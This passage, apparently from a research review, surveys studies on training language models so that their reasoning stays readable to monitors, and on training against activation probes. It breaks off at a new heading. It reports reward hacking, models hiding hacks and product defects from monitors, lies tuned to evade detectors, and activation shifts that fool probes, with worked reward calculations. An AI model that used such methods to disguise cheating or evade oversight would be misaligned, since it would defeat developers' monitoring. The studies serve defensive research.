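Here *X* is the prompt, *Z* the reasoning and *O* the output, and *H* is the uncertainty about the output, measured in bits. Suppose that on a coding task a model solves the problem half the time and otherwise writes a program that passes the tests without solving it. Someone who has seen only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about which program the model will write. If the reasoning always indicates which one, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reasoning is the same paragraph every time, the mutual information is 0. If the reasoning correctly indicates which program the model will write 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

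To turn this into a reward, the model makes *n* attempts at each prompt, and the training code computes how probable each output would have been after each of the *n* pieces of reasoning. Attempt *i* earns

*r*<sub>i</sub> = (1/|*o*<sub>i</sub>|) · [ log π(*o*<sub>i</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>i</sub>) − log( (1/*n*) Σ<sub>k</sub> π(*o*<sub>i</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>k</sub>) ) ]

where π is the probability the model assigns and |*o*<sub>i</sub>| is the length of the output. Suppose half the attempts contain reasoning that leads to the cheating program with probability 0.9, and the other half contain reasoning that leads to it with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.5. Ignoring length, a cheat that follows the first kind of reasoning earns log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85. A cheat that follows the second kind, which suggests honest work, earns log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.3. Misleading reasoning is therefore costly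 even though nobody has labelled either program as a cheat. The model's own probabilities supply the whole reward, so training contains no monitor for the model to learn to evade.

A model could earn this reward without making its reasoning understandable to a monitor. For example, it could begin its reasoning with "Hmm" before cheating and "OK" before honest work. That word would carry a full bit of information about whether the model was going to cheat, but no monitor could read it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper from an overlapping team, shows that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract the information in the reasoning, or may extract it but misjudge it.

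To discourage private codes, Anwar and colleagues set a budget, ε, for how far the model's outputs may depart from those the starting model would have produced after the same prompt and reasoning. If "Hmm" did not lead the starting model to cheat, using it as a code for cheating incurs a penalty. The limit would not remove a code that the starting model already used. It also leaves the model free to write different reasoning, so its behaviour can still change. The model may keep cheating and write reasoning that reveals it, which they call revelation, or switch to reasoning that leads to honest work, which they call replacement.

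They also cap the reward within each group of attempts, so the most informative quarter all receive the same reward. This focuses training on the least informative reasoning, where a monitor is most likely to fail.

### Repairing damaged reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative during earlier training. One was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to reason more briefly. Another language model rated its reasoning for how fully it covered the steps behind the answer and how easily a person could follow it. Training for mutual information restored 56% of the lost rating on a set of hard science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It also restored 42% on a broad knowledge test and 24% on competition mathematics, though the model had not trained on either. Rewarding the model just for longer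 reasoning was competitive with this method, so the result is weak evidence for mutual information in particular.

The coding experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers had trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They counted a program as a hack if it passed those tests but failed hidden ones. The table shows results for the damaged model and for three attempts to repair it.

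| Model | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks the monitor flagged | Other attempts it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mutual information, no limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

One task was to convert degrees to radians. The damaged model's reasoning gave the general formula, but its program returned answers only for 90 and 60 degrees, the two values in the visible tests. After repair, one version of the model still wrote that program, but its reasoning stated that the program would handle only those two values, and the monitor flagged it.

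On tasks where both models cheated, the monitor flagged 37.8% of the repaired model's hacks and fewer than 2% of the damaged model's. The repaired model cheated less overall, which might have left only hacks that were easier to spot, but that does not explain the gap on these shared tasks. The monitor still missed most of the repaired model's hacks on them.

Correct programs became four times as common after training, although nothing in the training rewarded them. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues gave the repaired model's reasoning to the damaged model and had it write the programs. The damaged model solved 47.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning and 48.2% when the repaired model wrote the programs. Training had changed the model's reasoning but had hardly changed how it turned that reasoning into programs. This is also evidence against the model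 having learned a private code during training, since the damaged model would not have understood it.

The last damaged model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B acting as a customer-support agent. It had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects, and from other documents that a monitor would read its reasoning and that detection could lead to shutdown. It denied defects in 55.6% of conversations about defective products, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these deceptions. After repair, the denial rate fell to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the deceptions. The repair was incomplete, because the model had denied defects less than 1% of the time before it saw the documents.

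### Models that started undamaged

A method that only repairs damage would be of limited use to developers who hadn't caused any, so Anwar and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek reasoning model that they had not damaged first. They used three collections of harmful requests. A monitor and a probe each predicted from part of the reasoning whether the answer would be safe. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on safe answers and on unsafe answers. Guessing would score 50%.

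| Collection | Monitor, before and after | Probe, before and after | Unsafe answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8%, 74.6% | 71.4%, 80.2% | 25.7%, 19.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1%, 73.4% | 74.1%, 77.1% | 31.1%, 22.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5%, 69.8% | 68.5%, 73.6% | 21.9%, 22.8% |

Longer reasoning does not explain the gains, because the reasoning became slightly shorter and a reward for longer reasoning lowered the monitor's accuracy on all three collections. On StrongREJECT, however, the monitor's F1 score for unsafe answers fell from 57.7% to 53.9%, probably in part because unsafe answers had become rarer. F1 combines the share of unsafe answers the monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

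There is mixed evidence that the reasoning became more faithful as well as more useful to a monitor. In the coding and customer-support experiments, cutting the reasoning short changed the outcome more after training than before, and the output matched the reasoning more often. On the harmful requests, the reasoning did not influence the answer any more than it had before training. On science questions, the share of undamaged reasoning with at least one passage that clearly shifted the final answer rose from 41.9% to between 43.4% and 45.5%, an increase within the margin of error.

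The method undoes some of the shortening of the reasoning, and on a set of ethical questions it roughly doubled the reasoning's length. Scoring every output after every piece of reasoning also takes a lot of compute when there are many attempts, especially for agents that take many steps. The method depends on the limit on outputs, without which the compressed model's accuracy on the science questions fell from 44.3% to 27.4%.

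### Naming what changed the decision

A model's reasoning can make its answer easy to predict and still omit why the model favoured that answer. For example, a model swayed by a professor's opinion might write an argument for option A that never mentions the professor, and then choose A.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for mentioning a factor exactly when that factor changed its decision. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the model now answers that Jordan wants to take credit, its explanation should mention the word, but if the answer stays the same, it shouldn't. The reward is 1 when the explanation follows this rule and 0 when it doesn't.

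The test score is the correlation between whether an inserted phrase changed the model's decision and whether its explanation mentioned the phrase. A model that always mentions the phrase scores 0, as does one that never does. Inserted phrases changed the decision in half of the cases, so out of 100 insertions, a model that mentioned 40 of the 50 that changed its decision and 10 of the 50 that didn't would score 0.6.

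For randomly inserted words, reinforcement learning raised the score from near 0 to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3, both with about eight billion weights. For hints such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, the paper reports scores of 0.66 and 0.61. It reports the same two hint scores for a different kind of training, so one pair may be a mistake. That training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became good at detecting this influence but still left the insertion out of their explanations.

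The gains carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on hints. Training it on hints did not help with random words, and Qwen3 showed no transfer in either direction.

Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models were gaming the training. The models had not learned to copy large parts of the question to be sure of mentioning the right word, but their explanations did get shorter, especially when they judged an insertion harmless. The researchers labelled which insertions mattered using only the original model, so some labels may have become false as training changed the model. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from decisions shifting towards the old labels, which would mean the model had changed its behaviour to fit the explanations.

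### From one style of explanation to another

If training teaches a model something general about its own decisions, its explanations should also improve in styles it wasn't trained on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested this with a model that classified short texts. They blanked out each word in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, then used that word to write training explanations in three styles. For "I hate waking up early", the explanation could name the word "hate", rewrite the sentence with "hate" blanked out, or replace "hate" with "love" to reverse the classification. An explanation counted as faithful if making the edit it implied changed the model's classification.

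The table shows the share of the larger model's explanations that were faithful on sentiment analysis when it was trained and tested on the same style.

| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace it | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training the model on correct classifications did not produce similar gains. Most other combinations of model, task and style improved, though a few got worse. Training in one style tended to help with the others, so a model trained only to name words became better at rewriting sentences. Transfer to new tasks was less reliable. A model trained to name words in sentiment analysis gained 7.2 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and 4.4 on classifying news, but the other two styles did not transfer consistently.

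Even after training, most explanations failed the test in nearly every setting. The explanations used for training passed only 30% to 44% of the time, presumably because changing one word often cannot reverse a verdict. Doi and colleagues also chose the training words by blanking them out, and their test used much the same operation. Their result therefore shows that a model can learn to predict the outcome of one test of faithfulness, but not whether it would do better on a very different one.

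### Explanations that encode the answer

The main objection to all these methods is that a faithfulness score is also a proxy, so training can exploit it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found a case of this in systems that train two networks together. A selector looks at a whole image and picks out some of its pixels, and a predictor has to classify the image from those pixels alone. Training rewards correct predictions and keeps the number of pixels small. This seems likely to produce faithful explanations, since pixels that let the predictor recover the answer ought to be the important ones.

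One popular method of this kind, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. A single pixel can't show the shape of a digit. The selector was classifying the image itself and encoding the answer in the pixel's position, as if one position meant 3 and another meant 7, and the predictor had learned to decode it. With 784 pixels and only ten digits, there were plenty of positions to use. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of features never selects more than one feature.

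The selector and predictor can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, a heart scan might best predict survival if troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray if it is normal. The selector can pick the scan or the X-ray and leave out troponin, because the predictor can infer from that choice whether troponin was normal.

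To expose the code, they trained a separate evaluator to classify digits from random sets of pixels. It was not trained on the selector's choices, and it scored 11.4% on L2X's single pixels, close to guessing. An evaluator trained on the selected pixels would have missed the problem, because it could have learned the code as well. To fix the problem, they also trained the predictor on random sets of pixels, so the selector had to choose pixels that were informative in their own right. With this change, the evaluator scored 86.7%. Two radiologists also ranked the explanations from four methods on 50 chest X-rays, and gave the new method an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the next best.

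Mutual-information training can fail in the same way, because one model writes both the reasoning and the output and could develop a code between them. The limit on outputs serves the same purpose as the separately trained predictor, but only as a penalty. The better safeguard in the coding experiment was a check after training, in which a monitor not used in training caught far more hacks. Anwar and colleagues also tested a cruder form of encoding, in which the model copies its final answer into its reasoning, and found that removing the copies hardly affected the gains.

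### Training on one measure and scoring the others

Training can also raise a faithfulness score without any code, by improving only the property that the score happens to measure. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested for this by training on one measure and scoring the model on the others. They define the *faithfulness gain transfer* from measure *f*<sub>i</sub> to measure *f*<sub>j</sub> as

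δ(*f*<sub>i</sub>, *f*<sub>j</sub>) = *f*<sub>j</sub>(*c*′) − *f*<sub>j</sub>(*c*)

where *c* is reasoning from the original model and *c*′ is reasoning from the model trained on *f*<sub>i</sub>. A positive δ means that training on one measure also improved the other.

Four of their six measures alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. One cuts the reasoning short, another inserts a mistake, a third replaces the text with meaningless filler, and a fourth rewords its beginning. If the reasoning is faithful, the answer should change in every case except rewording. The fifth measure compares the words in the question that influenced the reasoning with those that influenced the answer. The sixth alters the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes.

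For each question, the researchers sampled several pieces of reasoning, scored their faithfulness on one measure, and trained the model either to imitate the most faithful one or to prefer it to the least faithful. They used three open models of four to eight billion weights and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Training on the measure based on question words required too much computation, so they used that measure only for scoring.

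| Measure used in training | Measures used in scoring | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | The other five | 47 of 55 |
| One that alters the reasoning | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| One that alters the reasoning | The other three that alter it | 96 of 144 |

The first row's counts leave out one setting where training went badly, Llama trained by imitation on the logic questions. If training had no effect on the other measures, about half the comparisons would still improve by chance, so 96 of 144 is a modest result. The gains were also small, averaging 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training across all measures, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. Accuracy on the questions generally held steady or rose.

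Rewording gave the worst results. Scores on it improved in only 19 of 36 comparisons when the researchers trained on the other three alterations, and fell in 8 of 12 when they trained on inserted mistakes. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two measures conflict. A model does well on inserted mistakes if its answer is sensitive to changes in the reasoning, but does well on rewording if its answer ignores changes that don't affect the meaning. Training a model to be more sensitive can make it react to rewording as well as to mistakes.

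Combining separately trained models made the conflict easier to see. Merging the Llama model trained on shortened reasoning with the one trained on filler raised the score for shortened reasoning from 0.12 to 0.38 and the score for filler from 0.15 to 0.38. But the rewording score, which should be close to 0, moved further from it, from −0.022 to −0.040. The average alone would have shown a large gain in faithfulness. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints this work, Sun (2026) argues that no single measure is sufficient across tasks.

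Sun and colleagues show how far the six measures agree under training, but they do not claim that any of them is valid. In one of their examples, a model asked for a good way to improve health chose a spa trip but wrote that its benefits were mainly cosmetic. After training, it chose the spa trip and wrote that rest is good for health. The new reasoning fits the answer better, but it may be either a better description of how the model chose or just a better argument for the choice.

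### Behaviour the model has reason to hide

All six measures test whether the answer depends on what the model wrote, or whether both depend on the same parts of the question. None tests whether the model leaves out a cause that researchers planted. Hint tests do this, but Sun and colleagues excluded them because Young had found that the results depend on the scoring. A model could therefore improve on all six measures and still conceal the influence a developer most wants to know about.

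A convincing result would need gains on tests that training never used, including tests where the experimenters know the hidden cause and the model gets more reward by concealing it. Cheah and colleagues know the cause, but they rewarded their models for disclosing it, so the models gained nothing by hiding it. The coding experiment by Anwar and colleagues comes closer, because the model had learned to hide its hacks and the monitor that later caught them was not used in the repair. But during the repair, the model was no longer rewarded for passing tests or evading the monitor, so it had no incentive to keep hiding its hacks.

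A harder test would bring both rewards back after the repair and measure whether the monitor's catch rate stays near 37% or returns to 1.4%. The team's earlier paper used mutual information alongside task and monitor rewards to prevent reasoning from degrading. Anwar and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how well the newer method's gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion, particularly as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

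## Does training against a probe change the behaviour or only the reading?

A probe's score can fall because the model has stopped misbehaving, or because its activations have changed so that the probe no longer detects the misbehaviour. Experiments have produced both outcomes. Part of the explanation is mathematical, because the way a developer uses the score in training determines what the score directly affects.

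### Two routes from the score to the weights

The direct route adds λ*p*(*h*) to the loss, where *p*(*h*) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is the probe's score for the unwanted behaviour, read from the activations *h* at one layer. The slope of σ is *p*(1 − *p*), so the gradient of the new term with respect to the activations is

λ*p*(1 − *p*)*w*

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activations along −*w*, the direction in which the score falls fastest. It does this by using the chain rule to update every weight that helped produce *h*. The formula doesn't include the text the model writes, so if the activations move along −*w* while the text stays the same, the new term falls just as it would if the model behaved better.

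The push is also weakest when the probe's output *p* is close to 0 or 1. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when *p* = 0.5 but about 0.01 when *p* = 0.99, so a blatant case gets roughly one twenty-fifth of the push a borderline case gets.

The indirect route puts the score in a reward. A response *y* to a prompt *x* might earn *R*(*y*) = *R*<sub>task</sub>(*y*) − λ*p*(*h*(*y*)). Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which sample several responses and average

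(*R*(*y*) − *R̄*) · ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)

over them to find the direction in which to change the weights θ. Here *R̄* is the average reward and π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *y*. The probe's score affects only the bracket, which is a single number. It determines how strongly training makes this text more or less likely, and no gradient flows through the probe.

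If the probe reads the model being trained, then *R* itself depends on θ, and the exact gradient of the expected reward has a second term, the average of ∇<sub>θ</sub>*R*(*y*). This term includes −λ*p*(1 − *p*)*w* backpropagated to the weights, which is the gradient from the direct route. Policy-gradient methods omit this term, so they don't directly train the model to represent the same text differently.

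Training against a probe can favour text that fools the probe. Suppose two responses contain the same cheat and each earns a task reward of 3. One cheats openly and the probe scores it 0.9, while the other surrounds the cheat with reassuring comments and scores 0.2. If the penalty is λ times the probe score and λ is 3, their total rewards are 0.3 and 2.4. The average is 1.35, so training makes the open version rarer and the disguised version more common. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did, would not prevent this. Because the same weights produce every response, making some text more likely can also change the activations on other text.

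### A boundary that moves

Suppose a probe gives harmful cases a raw score, *w*·*h* + *b*, of +2 and harmless cases −2, and flags anything above 0. Suppose training against it then lowers every score by 5, so harmful cases score −3 and harmless ones −7. The probe now flags nothing, and if the two groups are the same size, the average of *p* falls from 0.50 to 0.02. Despite this apparent success, a new boundary at −5 would separate the groups perfectly, and the model may be as harmful as before. It could produce the whole shift by adding one constant vector, −5*w*/|*w*|², to its activations at the layer the probe reads.

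The old probe's AUC stays at 1.0 throughout because the ranking of the cases has not changed. A high AUC after training therefore doesn't show that the probe's scores still cross the threshold for flagging a case. Even if a refitted probe separates the cases perfectly, finding out whether the behaviour has changed takes a separate measurement of what the model does.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a shift of this kind. A probe on the original model distinguished problems with derivable answers from those without with 99% accuracy, and a positive score meant "derivable". After ten reinforcement learning runs, the average score in each run was between +22 and +27 for derivable problems and between +2 and +13 for the others. At its original cutoff, the probe would classify a typical problem of either kind as derivable, but it still separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99.

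A probe can also rank examples in reverse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that truth probes fitted only on contexts in which the model was compliant had an AUC near zero in deceptive contexts, far worse than guessing. Probes fitted on both kinds of context reached an AUC of 1.000 at the final layer. An old probe can therefore fail completely while the information it was meant to detect is still in the model.

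### Toxicity in a small model

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried training directly against a probe and a gentler method that uses a probe only to choose training data. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, to respond to toxic online comments.

For the gentler method, they sampled five responses to each comment and paired the one that a scorer rated least toxic with the one it rated most toxic. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. The scorer was either an ordinary text classifier, a single probe, or the average of ten probes. Before training, the toxicity rate was 0.23.

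| Scorer that chose the pairs | Toxicity rate | AUC of the training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The researchers fitted the held-out probes to the original model and did not use them in training. They fitted the retrained probes to each finished model. Training with each of the three scorers made the model less toxic. Surprisingly, training with the text classifier weakened the probes the most, even though the classifier did not use the model's activations.

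Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference learning relies on the features that separate preferred from rejected responses, and so preserves them. This explanation is doubtful as it stands, because all three versions were trained only on pairs of texts, and the probes' scores were never part of the loss. Perhaps the pairs selected using a probe differed more along that probe's direction, so training on them strengthened that direction.

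The evidence is weak in any case. The researchers ran each version once, on one small model, and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.14 is three responses. The text classifier supplied both the labels for the probes and the final toxicity rates, so there is no independent check on the results.

For the direct route, they fine-tuned the model to reproduce toxic comments and added the penalty λ*p*(*h*) to the loss. Someone might do this to train a model on unfiltered social media without it picking up the tone. Ordinary fine-tuning raised toxicity from 0.22 to 0.38, and adding the penalty reduced this only to 0.35, with either one probe or ten. Because the comments were fixed text, the model could lower the penalty only by changing its activations. Increasing λ did not reliably help. Across three ways of combining ten probes and values of λ from 1 to 1,000, toxicity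 ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.40 without a penalty.

After training directly against a single probe, that probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. Retrained probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the scores fell while the order of the cases stayed much the same, so a lower threshold would restore most of the accuracy. If so, the training moved the boundary somewhat and hardly changed the behaviour.

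### Letting the probe follow the model

A uniform shift lowers the model's loss only while the probe's boundary stays fixed. If the developer refits the probe in the worked example, the boundary moves to −5 and the harmful cases at −3 are again 2 above it, so the shift has no lasting benefit. The model can then achieve a lasting reduction in loss by no longer producing harmful text or, as Nanda feared, by no longer representing harm in any form that a probe can read.

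*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) tested whether training against a probe changes behaviour in models that complied with harmful requests, either because researchers had removed their ability to refuse or because they had never had it. It compared frozen probes with probes that continued training or were retrained from scratch after every step. With frozen probes, training moved the models' activations across the probe's boundary, but their responses stayed largely harmful. Training against either kind of updated probe substantially reduced harmful responses and made the models modestly less useful. After training, a newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer.

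*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a very similar experiment in more detail and extends it to honesty. It also sends gradients directly through the probe, but replaces *p* with the loss max(0, 1 + *z*), where *z* is the raw score. This loss pushes every score down equally hard until it falls below −1, so blatant cases no longer get the weakest push. At each step, the model wrote new responses and was updated to lower their scores, while a KL penalty limited other changes. The researchers then trained the probe a little further on the same 1,500 labelled texts, using the updated model's activations.

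With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero, but the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type. With updated probes, harmfulness fell well below 0.40, and scores on general tests stayed close to the original model's.

The honesty experiment used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and measured how often it avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs under pressure. Training with one updated linear probe raised its score from 0.47 to 0.63, and training with a group of linear probes, any of which could flag a response, raised it to 0.75. When asked to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote about suppressed records and a hoax, while the trained model said the claim was false.

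Harmlessness also improved, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one trained model explained that "bomb" can mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A large share of responses, especially from one of the two models, were disrupted text. Training certainly changed the behaviour, but the probe only penalized harmful activations and gave no guidance on what a good answer would look like.

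Probes fitted from scratch to the trained models had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the originals. So the method Nanda worried about most left the concepts readable, and it also worked better than the frozen probe.

Two details make these results less conclusive than they look. The researchers used scores on the same 100 prompts to choose which version of the honesty model to report, which inflates the measured gain. They also measured the AUC for harmfulness on texts from an existing dataset. This shows that the trained model still distinguishes harmful text when it reads it, but not that a probe would catch the model's own harmful responses.

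### Lie detectors that label the data

A developer might also use a probe to help people label training data. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on about 65,000 invented conversations, each with a truthful answer and a lie. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

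The simulated labellers preferred a lie to the truth unless a lie detector exposed it. They valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. The detector, a logistic probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on 5% of the data. It read only the original model's activations, and the researchers used it only to label existing answers.

The models learned from these labels in two ways. With DPO, they trained on fixed pairs of answers. With GRPO, a policy-gradient method, they wrote new answers, and a second model trained on the labels predicted the reward for each. The results depended heavily on the share of lies that the detector had caught during labelling.

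| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, models lied in more than 85% of answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With DPO, the rate rose gradually as detectors caught fewer lies, and it stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Llama had lied in 22% of its answers before this training, so DPO mostly prevented lying from becoming more common.

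A short calculation shows that the GRPO models had learned something specific about the detector. If it catches a share *t* of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average of

−*t* + 2(1 − *t*) = 2 − 3*t*

The expected reward for lying indiscriminately exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if *t* is below one third. At *t* = 0.57, it would be 0.29, so a model that lies in 93% of its answers must have found lies that the detector tends to miss. Cundy and Gleave confirmed that these models evaded the detector almost every time. A model trained with DPO has much less opportunity to find such lies, because it never generates its own answers during training.

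The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, GRPO models under a weak penalty told undetected lies about 90% of the time, and the rate approached zero as the penalty increased. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. Under the weakest penalty, every answer began with "Responding with caution" in brackets, followed by a vague reference to the facts. A strong penalty discourages such odd text, and probably keeps the model to the kind of writing the detector can judge reliably.

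Many of the evasive lies were still detectable. In the run with the 57% detector, nearly all the answers scored below the boundary used in training, but many scored far above truthful answers. A lower boundary would have caught more of the lies but also flagged more truthful answers.

More effective training may require a more accurate detector. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a more accurate model of the rewards, training produced honesty instead of lying only once the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, up from about 60%. They warn that larger models might find a detector's weaknesses from fewer examples, although detectors also become somewhat more accurate as models grow.

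### A penalty for overwriting the tests

*Steering RL Training*, a coding benchmark released in December 2025, provides the most encouraging result for the indirect route. Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems, and the training code checked its solutions by calling a function named `run_tests()`. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one. Before training, the model tried this 0.09% of the time. In every run without a safeguard, the model learned the trick within about 100 steps, and the trained models used it to pass wrong solutions in 79% of test cases.

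The researchers fitted a logistic probe to the original model's activations, using solutions from models that had already learned to cheat. The probe had an AUC of 0.99. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe flagged a response, without passing gradients through the probe. The model did not learn to cheat in any of three runs. Each run produced about 51,000 responses, of which at most three were successful cheats.

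The probe did this with an accuracy of only 80% during training. For comparison, the researchers simulated a monitor by starting with the correct verdicts and flipping a random 10%. Although this monitor was 90% accurate, one of its three runs learned to cheat. The penalty was too small, as *Steering RL Training* shows with a calculation. A passing solution earned 3 points plus 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty was 3. When the monitor caught 90% of cheats, cheating earned on average

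0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that failed earned 0.5, so training favoured cheating over failing honestly. A penalty of 4 would have reduced the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have penalised solutions wrongly flagged as cheating more heavily.

Evasion appeared in a minority of runs across the benchmark. When the researchers used the probe to discard flagged responses instead of penalizing them, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs. The probe's accuracy fell sharply early in that run, and the cheating responses it missed contained more superfluous comments and misleading explanations. This resembles the disguised cheat in the earlier example, though the researchers treat the finding as tentative.

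That result comes from only three runs, and a larger follow-up qualifies it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used the same loophole with ten runs per method and twice as many training steps. Its standard probe was trained on other datasets, with no examples of this trick. A developer who doesn't know what the model will do would also lack such examples. Most runs with this probe still learned to cheat. A probe trained on examples of the trick suppressed cheating, as in the earlier study, which suggests that the training examples account for much of the difference between the two studies.

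Wong and colleagues also separated two ways a model can evade a probe, which are changing the text it writes and changing how it represents that text. They measured the effect of the text by running each response through the original model and scoring its activations with the probe. They measured the effect of the representation by comparing that score with the score from the trained model's activations on the same response. The model first wrote text that the probe misclassified, and its activations drifted only after cheating had become common. By the end, the trained model's activations scored an average of 0.24 lower than the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

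The gradient argument is correct that a reward gives no direct push to represent the same text differently, but the activations drifted anyway. The penalty seems to have contributed, since drift was somewhat larger in runs where the penalty made up more of the reward, although the correlation was weak. One possible reason is that training reinforces texts with low-scoring activations, and so strengthens whatever internal features those texts share.

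Activations can drift even when the behaviour stays good. The probe fitted on examples of the trick used data from three earlier runs. Its readings did not drift when the researchers repeated those runs with the probe in place. When they changed the order of the training data, the readings drifted by 0.32, although cheating stayed suppressed. A developer could therefore get the desired behaviour and still need a new probe.

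### When the behaviour changed

Behaviour changed most reliably when the probe remained accurate on the text and activations that training produced. Developers can help keep it accurate by refitting it, fitting it on the misbehaviour in question, or limiting how much training can change the model. Accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to how well a probe will work during training. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with random errors, even at 70% accuracy, did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate at the start. A model can learn to exploit a real probe's errors because the probe misses the same disguised misbehaviour each time, but random errors have no pattern to learn.

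The model also has to be capable of the good behaviour. Wong and colleagues first trained it without a monitor on hard problems, 20% of which it could solve at the start, and every run learned to cheat. When they mixed in easier problems, raising the initial solve rate to 49%, only 60% of runs did. Penalties can be too weak or too strong. Light, infrequent ones did nothing to stop the cheating. But when the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up writing only wrong answers, which lowered that score.

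The researchers then applied these lessons to medical questions, where the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. A simple probe penalty did not reduce this sycophancy. It fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without that partial credit, when they used easier questions and a more sensitive threshold, and discarded flagged responses instead of penalizing them. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Discarding responses had also stopped the activations from drifting in the coding task, though in some runs the model still cheated and wrote text that kept the probe from flagging it.

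The same changes largely failed on short biographies, where they reduced the rate of invented facts by only 9 percentage points. The reward in this task gave double weight to detail, and the model learned to make facts up. The probe caught 68% of cases in its training data but only about 30% of the fabrications that emerged during reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues' probes had reduced hallucinations, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to tell why the probe did so little here.

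## How much grading of the reasoning does damage?

In most experiments with monitors and probes, researchers deliberately apply pressure to every training example. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that they had accidentally put much lighter pressure on the reasoning of models they had already released. These accidents are examples of light pressure in full-scale training, but they weren't planned as experiments, so there is seldom an otherwise identical model with ungraded reasoning to compare against.

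### OpenAI's graders

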